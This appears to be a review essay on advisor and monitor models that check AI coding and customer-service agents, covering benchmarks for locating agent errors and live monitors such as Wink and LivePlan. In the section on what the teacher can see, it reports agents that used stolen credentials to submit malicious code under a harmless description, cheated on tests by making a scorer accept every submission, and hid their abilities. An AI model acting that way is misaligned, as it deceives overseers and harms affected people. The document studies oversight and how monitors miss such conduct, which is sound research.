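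In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested the same arrangement with Google's models, using Gemini 3 Flash as the execution agent and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the advisor. A small trained program decides when the agent consults the advisor. They tested the system on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 40 simulated customer service tasks from τ²-bench, and averaged the results over three runs.

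| Benchmark | Agent alone | Agent with advisor | Advisor does the task | Share of the gap closed | Cost compared with the advisor doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (Sonnet 5, Fable 5) | about 75% | 84% | 92% | about 53% | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Gemini) | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 68% | 48% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Gemini) | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 44% | 41% |
| τ²-bench (Gemini) | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 81% | 35% |

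In every row, the advisor did better when it carried out the task itself. On this evidence, using a more capable teacher saves money but doesn't let the pair solve more tasks than the stronger model could alone.

A cruder way to save money is to assign tasks at random to either the cheap model or the expensive one. By Krohn's figures, Sonnet 5 cost \$0.75 per task alone and \$1.40 with the advisor, and Fable 5 alone must have cost about \$2.22. Giving Fable 53% of the tasks would match the pair's score for about \$1.53 per task. The pair costs 13 cents less, but the figures are too rounded to put much weight on the difference. The Gemini advisor did better. Sowietzki and colleagues' system cost \$22.09 on SWE-bench Verified, and they calculate that a random mix with the same score would cost \$12.86 more.

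The Gemini gap reflects reasoning effort as well as capability. Flash ran at low effort and Pro at high effort, so part of the advisor's contribution was additional thinking, some of which Flash might have done itself at a higher setting.

### When the two models are nearly equal

Anthropic notes that the advisor helps less as the execution agent's capability approaches the advisor's. Its launch results are consistent with this, with the advisor adding 21.5 points for Haiku and 2.7 for Sonnet, but those gains come from different benchmarks.

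*Opera* reports results for a weaker and a stronger agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same critic, GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.5-9B scored about 24% alone and gained 12.4 points with the critic, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.9% alone and gained 7.9. The stronger agent gained fewer points, but it had fewer failures to fix. Its gain equals 23% of the tasks it failed alone, compared with 16% for the weaker agent.

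So at least some of the shrinkage comes from having less room to improve. A stronger agent leaves the teacher less to correct but may make better use of each correction. Tu and colleagues found something similar with self-criticism, where models with higher initial scores tended to gain a larger share of their possible improvement, with an average correlation of 0.50 across the benchmarks. They tested only eight models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

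At the other extreme, advice can't replace ability. Qwen3.5-9B solved no DeepSWE task with any of the critics.

### The reminder tests

The execution agent has to ask for advice, so it gets none when it doesn't realize it needs help. Anthropic found that execution agents tend to call the advisor too rarely in some areas, particularly coding, and tested a short reminder. If an agent hadn't called the advisor in its first turn, it received a message before its second turn that pointed this out and suggested a call if the task involved a difficult decision.

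The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet, and slightly lowered Opus's results. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks behind these figures.

Although the message was worded as a suggestion, Haiku called the advisor immediately in 98% of the runs in which it received the message, and Sonnet did so in 74%. On tasks where the agent would normally have made its first call at turn 7 or later, receiving the message at turn 2 coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic suggests that a call this early gives the advisor little to read and can replace a later, better-timed one.

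A stricter instruction, which required Haiku to consult the advisor before its first edit or other change, even for a one-line fix, had equally mixed effects. Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding benchmark rose by about 7.5 points, but its accuracy on 1,266 web research questions fell by about 4 points. A similar rule for Opus added 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had consulted the advisor too rarely, but led to needless consultations on others, and the overall effect was close to zero.

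These results matter for the capability argument because the advisor is just as capable at turn 2 as at turn 7, and only the transcript changes. An advisor that can't look anything up can only work with what the agent has already found, so a strong model consulted too early may have little to add.

### Errors that differ

Two models with the same accuracy can help each other if they fail on different questions. Suppose an agent and a teacher each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the teacher will be right on about 16 of the 20 questions the agent gets wrong, but if they fail on the same questions, it will be right on none of them.

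Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of how similar two models' errors are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, but the simple one is enough for this example. Two independent models with 80% accuracy agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of yes-or-no questions. If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa = 0.22/0.32 \approx 0.69$. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on ten, and since they are equally accurate, each is right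 on five of those. The teacher therefore has the right answer to five of the agent's 20 failures, instead of the 16 it would have if the models were independent.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model judging other models gives higher scores to those whose errors resemble its own, even after accounting for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

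So choosing a teacher from another company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. But both papers measure how models answer questions, and reviewing a run is a different task. A teacher that would have made the same mistake may still recognize it once the trajectory contains an error message or a strange result. Reviewing also gives the model a second chance, since a model doesn't make the same mistake on every attempt.

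Opera's results suggest that a critic's independence from the agent isn't decisive. If making different errors were the main advantage, the Claude critic should have clearly beaten the self-critics on DeepSWE, but it didn't for the two agents mentioned earlier. However, the critics also differ in capability, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of independence. A proper test would need several equally capable critics whose errors overlap with the agent's to different degrees.

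### When the teacher is the weaker model

Anthropic doesn't allow a model to act as an advisor to a stronger one. Its servers reject such a pairing, and Claude Code, its coding agent, leaves a lower-ranked advisor out of the main model's requests. Models of equal capability may advise each other. The rule is a product decision and isn't evidence that weaker advisors do harm.

If a problem is too hard for the critic, though, the critic can't tell a mistake from a correct step it doesn't understand, so it may object to both.

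*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a weak model can give feedback that helps a stronger model revise, even if the weak model can't solve the problem or judge a complete answer itself. The stronger model uses its own knowledge to do the difficult part. The paper uses this idea for training, but the argument would apply equally to a teacher reviewing a single run.

It applies only if the critique does not mislead. A critic that can't judge the work would struggle to meet that condition, unless the stronger model can recognize bad advice and ignore it. Tu and colleagues tested this by giving models a fixed verdict, either always "correct" or always "incorrect". Performance fell by an average of 7.6% on AIME 2025, a math competition, and by 2.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These drops are small compared with the one in Saha, Hase and Bansal's experiment,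 where performance fell to the level of random guessing, but a bare verdict is probably easier to disregard than a detailed false explanation.

Both positions assume that the weaker teacher sees only what the agent sees. With extra information, it has a much better chance of correcting the agent. Cuadron and Gupta's agents did better when told that their code had failed verification, even though that message came from tests, which can't reason. In the Django example, a weak model with access to the files could similarly search for the faulty pattern and report the second copy, even if it couldn't have written the fix.

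## Whether the teacher can find the mistake

A teacher that knows more than the agent still has to find the agent's mistake, which can mean three things. If the teacher can tell only that the run has failed or will fail, it can order a retry. To roll the run back, it also has to identify the step that went wrong. Unless it can explain why that step was wrong, the agent may well repeat the mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes a similar division and points out that an agent, unlike an ordinary program, can fail without raising an error.

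### The decisive error

Suppose an agent has to email a customer the total they paid last year, in euros. This example is invented.

1. The agent opens the list of payments and finds a column of amounts.
2. It assumes that the amounts are in euros. They are in dollars, according to a note it hasn't opened.
3. It runs a script to add them up, and the script crashes on a mistyped date.
4. It corrects the date and runs the script again, which gives 4,180.
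5. It emails the customer a total of €4,180.

The first visible error is the crash at step 3, but it did no harm, because the email would have been just as wrong if the script had worked the first time. The decisive error came at step 2, when the agent didn't open the note, though nothing in the record marks this as the decisive error. If the agent had opened the note, it would have converted the amounts and succeeded.

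Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this test into a definition. Let $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run $\tau$, let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that keeps everything before step $t$, replaces the mistaken action at $t$ with a correct one, and lets the later steps follow from the correction. The mistake at $t$ is decisive if $Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$. A run can have several decisive mistakes, since a correct email at step 5 would also have made the run above succeed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues therefore pick the earliest, $t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$.

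The definition describes an experiment, but most annotators only imagine running it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript, and that claims about causes need a real replay.

Replays can also differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they did, every copy matched the original.

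### Telling that a run has failed

An early test of model feedback gave poor results. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 180 travel plans, which GPT-4-Turbo then revised using feedback from one of four sources. Before revision, 7.2% of the plans met every requirement.

| Source of feedback | Plans that pass after one round | Plans improved | Plans made worse |
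|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 11.7% | 46.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.9% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Random content | 7.2% | 21.7% | 25.0% |

The models missed violations and flagged plans that had none. GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback was hardly better than random content, and after four rounds of GPT-4-Turbo's feedback the pass rate was 6.7%, lower than at the start. However, the rules came from the benchmark's own evaluation code, so they were almost certain to match what it checked. The study therefore shows the value of accurate feedback more than that of rules. Both models are also long out of date.

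Judging whether a whole run succeeded can still be hard. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, collected 660 runs of a customer service agent, of which 64 had succeeded. They had Mistral-24B, a fairly small model, judge each run, and it labelled 99% of them failures. When a failed run was paired with a successful one, the model's confidence in its verdict was higher for the failed run in only 43% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the steps in each run identified the failed one in 72% of pairs. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one.

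A monitor that read the agent's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, reached 79%. A teacher that sees only text has no access to these activations. Even this monitor would raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. For example, if 5% of runs fail and the monitor is allowed to flag 10% of the good ones, three in four alarms are false.

### Naming the step

Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues built, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the agent and the step responsible, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels in three ways:

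| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Read step by step and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The benchmark's best-known scores, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than chance at naming the step. On the longer records, though, it came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for reading step by step. That may be close enough for a teacher that sends a message, but not for one that has to choose where to roll back.

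These figures are averages over tests in which GPT-4o had the correct answer to the task and tests in which it didn't. On the shorter records, having the answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5%, so privileged information helps the teacher find the error as well as correct it.

Later methods have done better, with a best published step accuracy of 52% on the shorter records and 28% on the longer ones, according to Naagarajan and Streif. They also tested simple rules that name a step without reading the record. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right for 16% of the shorter records, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the longer ones. On three sets of customer service failures, always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

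The last step does so well there because most of these agents failed by giving up, and the label then goes on the point where they gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach, they found one in only 66, or 11%. That is a problem for the labels but fairly encouraging for teachers, because in the other 89% the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped, and a teacher would only have had to notice that the work was unfinished. The share of failures in which an action put the goal out of reach varies a lot, however, and was 87% in one set of telecom support tasks.

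Causing failures deliberately is one way to get more reliable labels, because the source of each failure is then known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. However, the errors are artificial and the runs average under eight steps.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps. In one of them, an agent planning a two-night trip recorded nightly room prices as totals for the whole stay. Later agents checked the budget and corrected a separate mistake in it, but every check missed the wrong room price. The agents would have looked careful to a teacher that read only the final checks.

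Half of the runs in this benchmark continue for 48 steps or more after the decisive error. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods identified the right step in 13.2% of runs, while Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method did so in 24.1%. Their method summarizes each run's record in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and compares it with earlier instructions to see whether the agent made the error or inherited it. On a subset of 200 runs, the method scored 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0% when it simply read the whole record.

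People don't reliably find the mistake either. When two annotators labeled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a model that misses the final label may still have found a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Checking this requires replaying the run with that step corrected.

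### Testing a diagnosis by replay

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) score a diagnosis by whether it works. Their agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy, a second customer with the same name or a delivery date that appears only in a photographed form. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent.

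The test has four steps:

1. A model reads a failed run, knowing that it failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The program restores the state before that step by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result is identical to the original.
3. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times.
4. It does the same five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

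The score is the difference between the two success rates,

$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the original action at step $t$, $a'$ is the replacement, and $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover by themselves. Restarting at a random step with the original action led to success 27.7% of the time, which a diagnosis would otherwise get credit for.

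The model can't send the agent an explanation, because it gets only one action and the program removes or shortens any free text in it. A real teacher can usually say more, so these scores may understate how much a good diagnosis helps.

Thirteen models tried to diagnose 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at 32.3, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Haiku scored 47.4 with a larger thinking budget. There were five failures that no model diagnosed correctly. Always blaming the last step didn't work here, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored 28.1 when it had to choose the last step and 45.2 when it could choose any step.

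In one failed run, an agent had paid a customer's refunds and sent an incomplete email. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five under the placebo. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 intervened nine steps earlier by having the agent look up an order. The agent then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount, and the agent failed all five attempts, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original action.

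So two different steps were reasonable answers, and a benchmark with one correct label per run would have marked one of them wrong. A wrong diagnosis was worse than none. Agreement with the other models was a poor predictor of successful repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of the runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

ReplayRCA counts a late fix as much as an early one, so it doesn't identify root causes. Counting them equally seems right for a teacher trying to rescue a run. A bigger limitation is that all the agents were small models with reasoning turned off, while the models diagnosing them could reason at length. An agent that reasons before it acts would probably make fewer mistakes that one action could fix.

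### Judging a run while it happens

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise the same 62 failing runs live, mixed with 25 that were going to succeed. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end.

| Model | Repair after the run | Repair live | Failing runs interrupted (of 62) | Successful runs interrupted (of 25) |
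|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | 43.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 | 3 |

The supervisors, unlike the Mistral judge, were very good at telling which runs were in trouble. But these runs were easier to tell apart than most, because Canale and Soulis had kept only those that ended the same way nearly every time they were restarted. Failures were also far more common than normal. If only 5% of runs were failing, a supervisor that interrupted 12% of the good ones would raise about 11 false alarms for every 5 correct ones.

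For three of the four models tested both ways, live repair was about as effective as diagnosis after the run, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower with live repair. It recognized every failing run, but in 40% of them it intervened before the step it named when it could see the whole run. Most of its interventions made the agent look something up, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. Only one model showed this problem, so it isn't clear whether others share it.

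DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best supervisors, was also the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs. It could reason at length as a supervisor but not as the agent. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can often correct its own work when something prompts it to recheck.

### What the teacher can see

All of this assumes that the record reliably shows what the agent did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives some reasons to doubt that. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them.

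The reviewing agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also that the investigation would have been impossible without the agents.

The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. This undercuts the idea that a teacher benefits from a fresh context, because a teacher that reads the agent's reasoning also reads its justifications and may come to share the assumption it was supposed to question.

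An agent's reasoning can also reveal misconduct. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had models search transcripts for misconduct. The strongest models caught nearly all cases of cheating on tests and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities, while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent transcripts. In one cheating case, the agent had written that the official scorer would now accept every submission. An agent that makes an honest mistake won't write such an admission, because it doesn't know it is wrong.

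The record may also contain only actions and results, without the agent's reasoning. The main loss to the teacher would be the agent's stated assumptions. In the payments example, an agent that writes "the amounts are in euros" gives the teacher a claim to check. If it writes nothing, the teacher has to notice that the agent never opened the note.

ReplayRCA suggests that teachers can notice when an agent hasn't looked at some of the information. In 33 of its failures, some of the information was in images, and in 17 of these the agent never opened any. Those 17 were easier to repair, scoring 50.2 points on average, compared with 27.6 when the agent had opened an image. Two of the diagnosing models couldn't see images, but they did about as well as the others on these tasks because they could still tell the agent to open one.

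## When the teacher steps in

A teacher that can find mistakes still needs a rule for when to check the agent's work and when to intervene. Apart from letting the agent ask for advice, there are four main options. The teacher can wait until the run ends and then have the agent start again with a new plan. It can check the run at fixed intervals, or only when a simple rule detects trouble. It can also step in once, at a set milestone such as the agent's first code change.

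A teacher that steps in early gives the agent more time to recover, but it also interrupts runs that would have gone well. The more often agents fix their own mistakes, the more of these interruptions are unnecessary.

### Errors that agents fix themselves

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents correct their own errors. They used ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 runs in which agents used desktop programs and websites. Two language models labeled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help, including 54.8% of those on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks. The median correction took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

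This looks far better than the one run in seven in which Rahman and colleagues' agents caught a mistake without an error message. But ReInBench includes many small slips that show up on the screen immediately, while an agent that relies on a false assumption often gets no visible sign of its mistake. In one ReInBench run, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site. It noticed on the next step and reopened the site three steps later.

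When a teacher comments as soon as an error appears on a desktop task, its help is needed only about 45% of the time, because the agent corrects the other errors itself. If the teacher waits two steps, at least half of those self-corrections have already happened, and about 62% of the remaining errors need help. A short wait therefore prevents some unnecessary comments, but more than a third of those that remain would still be unnecessary. Waiting is also riskier when the agent can do something irreversible. In the payments example, the agent emailed the wrong total only three steps after its decisive mistake.

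Duan and colleagues also built a program, ReCoF, that predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will fix it. For the three agents tested, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never fixed, and about 70% of its warnings were right. No teacher acted on the predictions, so we don't know whether doing so would have rescued more runs.

Letting agents fix their own errors may also help them fix similar errors later. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. However, a type of error that is easy to fix once is probably easy to fix again, which would produce the same pattern.

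Fixing only some of the errors doesn't seem to help much. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Hard tasks probably account for part of the gap, but one uncorrected error often seems enough to make a run fail.

### Checking at fixed intervals

Meta uses a monitor called Wink on its own programmers' coding agents (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, *Wink*, 2026). While the agent works, a second model reads the run every few steps. It looks for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and repeated misuse of tools, which together affect about 30% of runs. If it finds any of these, Wink adds advice to the agent's conversation.

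Nanda and colleagues report that 91% of runs with a single intervention recovered, meaning that a model reviewing the next 15 steps found progress and no return of the same misbehavior. The agent may still have failed the task, and these runs weren't compared with similar runs left alone. A separate experiment did make that comparison, checking for misbehavior every five steps. The checks found it 18.6% of the time when Wink only watched and 15.1% of the time when it also gave advice. This effect is much smaller partly because advice can't prevent the first misbehavior in a run, but some of the runs that recovered would surely have done so without intervention.

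Nanda and colleagues also ran a 15-day test with Wink switched on for half of the live traffic. Wink reduced token use per session by 5.3% and the number of times a programmer had to step in by 4.2%. These gains are modest, and the test didn't measure whether the finished code was correct. They also noticed that some advice arrived after the agent had already recovered.

Two other systems use a similar schedule. SWE-PRM reviews a coding agent's latest steps against a list of common inefficiencies, usually every five steps. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that rewrites its own code. Its overseer runs every 30 seconds or after key events, and can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel it.

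Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, describe an advisor that checked a coding agent every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the code that contained the bug, but the advisor concluded that the agent hadn't found it yet and told it to keep exploring. The advisor suggested a fix only after step 15, when the agent had already decided to give up. Liu and colleagues use this as an example of late feedback from a fixed schedule, but the advisor's misreading at step 10 did at least as much damage as the schedule.

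### How LivePlan follows a run

Their alternative, LivePlan, appeared in August 2026. It uses fixed rules, which need no language model, to detect trouble, and calls an advisor model only after a rule fires. The rules work on two compact records of the run, a graph and a string, which come from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

In the graph, each distinct action is a node, and arrows connect the actions in the order the agent took them. If the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to its existing node. LivePlan also adds the agent's thoughts as nodes so it can detect circular reasoning.

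Each letter in the string represents one action and shows its phase of the work: navigation (N), reproduction of the bug (R), patching (P) or validation (V). The phase depends on context, so the same test counts as reproduction before the agent changes any code and as validation afterward.

The 2025 paper describes two runs in which agents fixed the same Django bug. In LivePlan's letters, the run with the model Devstral would be roughly NNNNRPPPPPNPV. The agent found the file, wrote a test, made several edits, looked at the file again, made one more edit and ran the test. It tried the same failed edit twice, which appears in the graph as an arrow from a node to itself. The DeepSeek-V3 run would be NNNNNNP, because the agent made one edit and submitted it without a test. LivePlan would have flagged the repeated edit in the Devstral run. It would also have blocked DeepSeek-V3's submission,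 even though the fix was correct.

LivePlan has ten signals, which fall into four groups:

| Signal | What the agent does | LivePlan's response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | Patches before locating the bug, or tries to finish without a patch or without validation | Blocks the action |
| Oscillation | Repeats the same reasoning or cycle of actions without progress | Blocks the action |
| Long stagnation | Stays in one phase for more than seven steps | Allows the action and adds advice |
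| Repeated action | Returns to something it has already done | Allows the action and adds advice |

The seven-step limit comes from runs without a monitor, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps for successes and 7.6 for failures. Because these averages are close, the limit will also catch many runs that are going well. This is a good reason not to block an agent that reaches the limit, since a difficult bug can require a long search.

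### From a signal to advice

LivePlan follows the same procedure at every step:

1. The agent proposes an action. Before running it, LivePlan provisionally adds it to the graph and the string and checks the rules.
2. If no rule fires, LivePlan runs the action.
3. If a rule fires, LivePlan selects a ready-made message for that signal.
4. If at least five steps have passed since the advisor model last gave advice, LivePlan calls it again. The advisor reads the bug report, the steps since the last signal, the previous advice and the ready-made message. It recommends only the next step, and its advice replaces the ready-made message.
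5. If the signal is a blocking one, LivePlan discards the action and sends the agent the advice. Otherwise it runs the action and then adds the advice.
6. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the next action through so that the run can't stall forever.

The waiting period in step 4 counts only actions that ran, so if LivePlan blocks several actions in a row, the advisor can write new advice for only one of them. The agent gets ready-made messages for the rest.

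One of the paper's cases is a bug in Ansible, a program for managing computers. Without a monitor, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch, then got stuck writing test scripts that wouldn't run properly, and the run failed at step 55.

With LivePlan, the agent again wrote an incomplete patch and began testing. At step 22, the long stagnation rule fired because the agent had spent too long in validation. This signal doesn't block the agent's action, so the procedure adds the advice afterward. The advisor recommended that the agent stop its improvised tests and instead inspect and change the program's core logic. The agent did so, fixed the right code, ran a more focused test and submitted a correct patch at step 33.

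The rule detected only that the agent had been testing for a long time, and it would also have fired if the patch had been complete. The advisor model still had to work out what to do.

### Results on SWE-bench Pro

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan on 264 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro with three execution agents, all running in SWE-agent, an open-source coding framework. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. They compared LivePlan with three other kinds of teacher:

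- SAGE, a method from Hayashi, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement*. The agent completes a run, a model reviews it and writes a new plan, and the agent starts again with that plan.
- LivePlan with only the ready-made messages.
- A periodic advisor, which gives advice every five steps and uses no rules. It stands in for SWE-PRM and Wink, which Liu and colleagues couldn't run.

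The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the cost per task.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 21.76% (\$0.05) | 13.17% (\$0.78) | 52.5% (\$0.24) |
| SAGE | 18.79% (\$0.23) | 18.18% (\$1.16) | 50.38% (\$0.34) |
| Ready-made messages | 25.00% (\$0.11) | 18.94% (\$0.98) | 54.17% (\$0.23) |
| Periodic advisor | 28.79% (\$0.12) | 26.14% (\$0.84) | 54.54% (\$0.32) |
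| LivePlan | 34.09% (\$0.15) | 28.41% (\$1.04) | 57.95% (\$0.24) |

LivePlan scored highest with every agent. The advisor itself cost only 1 to 6 cents per task, but DeepSeek-V3's cost tripled, mainly because LivePlan stopped it from submitting untested work, which lengthened its runs from 16 steps to 30.

The strongest agent, MiniMax-M2.5, gained the least, at 5.45 points, but it also had the fewest failures to fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the three agents (MiniMax-M2.5 last) gained 11.2, 10.6 and 5.0 points, or 18%, 17% and 19% of the tasks they had failed alone. By that measure, MiniMax-M2.5 benefited as much as the others. On SWE-bench Pro, the shares were 16%, 18% and 11%, so it gained less there even relative to its number of failures. MiniMax-M2.5 also had a different advisor, which may have affected the result.

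The agents needed different kinds of help. LivePlan detected plan violations in 80.7% of DeepSeek-V3's runs on SWE-bench Pro and oscillation in 95.5%, compared with 1.9% and 10.3% for MiniMax-M2.5. Much of LivePlan's work with DeepSeek-V3, the older model, was correcting these basic problems, and newer agents may not need that help.

### Runs gained and lost

The total score hides how many runs each method rescued and how many it spoiled. The table gives the two counts in that order.

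| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 19 / 26 | 28 / 12 | 16 / 22 |
| Ready-made messages | 25 / 16 | 28 / 13 | 15 / 15 |
| Periodic advisor | 35 / 16 | 42 / 11 | 22 / 17 |
| LivePlan | 33 / 2 | 38 / 2 | 21 / 7 |

The periodic advisor rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan with each of the three agents, but LivePlan did better overall because it lost far fewer. Liu and colleagues attribute the periodic advisor's weaker results to misleading advice. However, they also ran each agent alone twice, and I estimate from their figures that the second run failed some 13 to 16 of the tasks that the first had solved. The periodic advisor lost about as many, which is weak evidence that its advice did harm. LivePlan lost far fewer than that, presumably because it also rescued runs that would have failed by chance.

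To reduce the effect of chance, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the tasks where the agent alone had the same outcome in both runs. This left 222 tasks for DeepSeek-V3, 213 for Gemini and 234 for MiniMax. LivePlan still scored highest, with gains of 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points. These gains are 35% to 42% smaller than the original ones, though Liu and colleagues call them comparable. LivePlan's lead over the periodic advisor also shrank, from 14, 6 and 9 tasks to 7, 1 and 5. Some effect of chance remains, because two runs can match even when the outcome isn't fixed.

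SAGE's losses with DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2.5 could also be due to chance. If SAGE made no difference, splits at least as uneven as these would occur more than a third of the time. Still, one of the failures shows how a complete plan can go wrong. The advisor's plan was for Gemini to write a class in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch, although it had solved the task without the advisor.

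Hayashi and colleagues got better results on SWE-bench Verified, where SAGE raised the scores of all six models they tested by 0.4 to 4.8 points. In those tests the agent's own model wrote the plan, and most of the agents were much stronger than DeepSeek-V3. A stronger agent may be better at noticing that a plan is wrong. Hayashi and colleagues also checked how much of the gain came from having two attempts. GPT-5-mini solved 58.6% of the tasks alone, 59.2% when a model chose the better of two independent attempts, and 61.8% with SAGE. It solved 56.0% when it had to reflect after every step.

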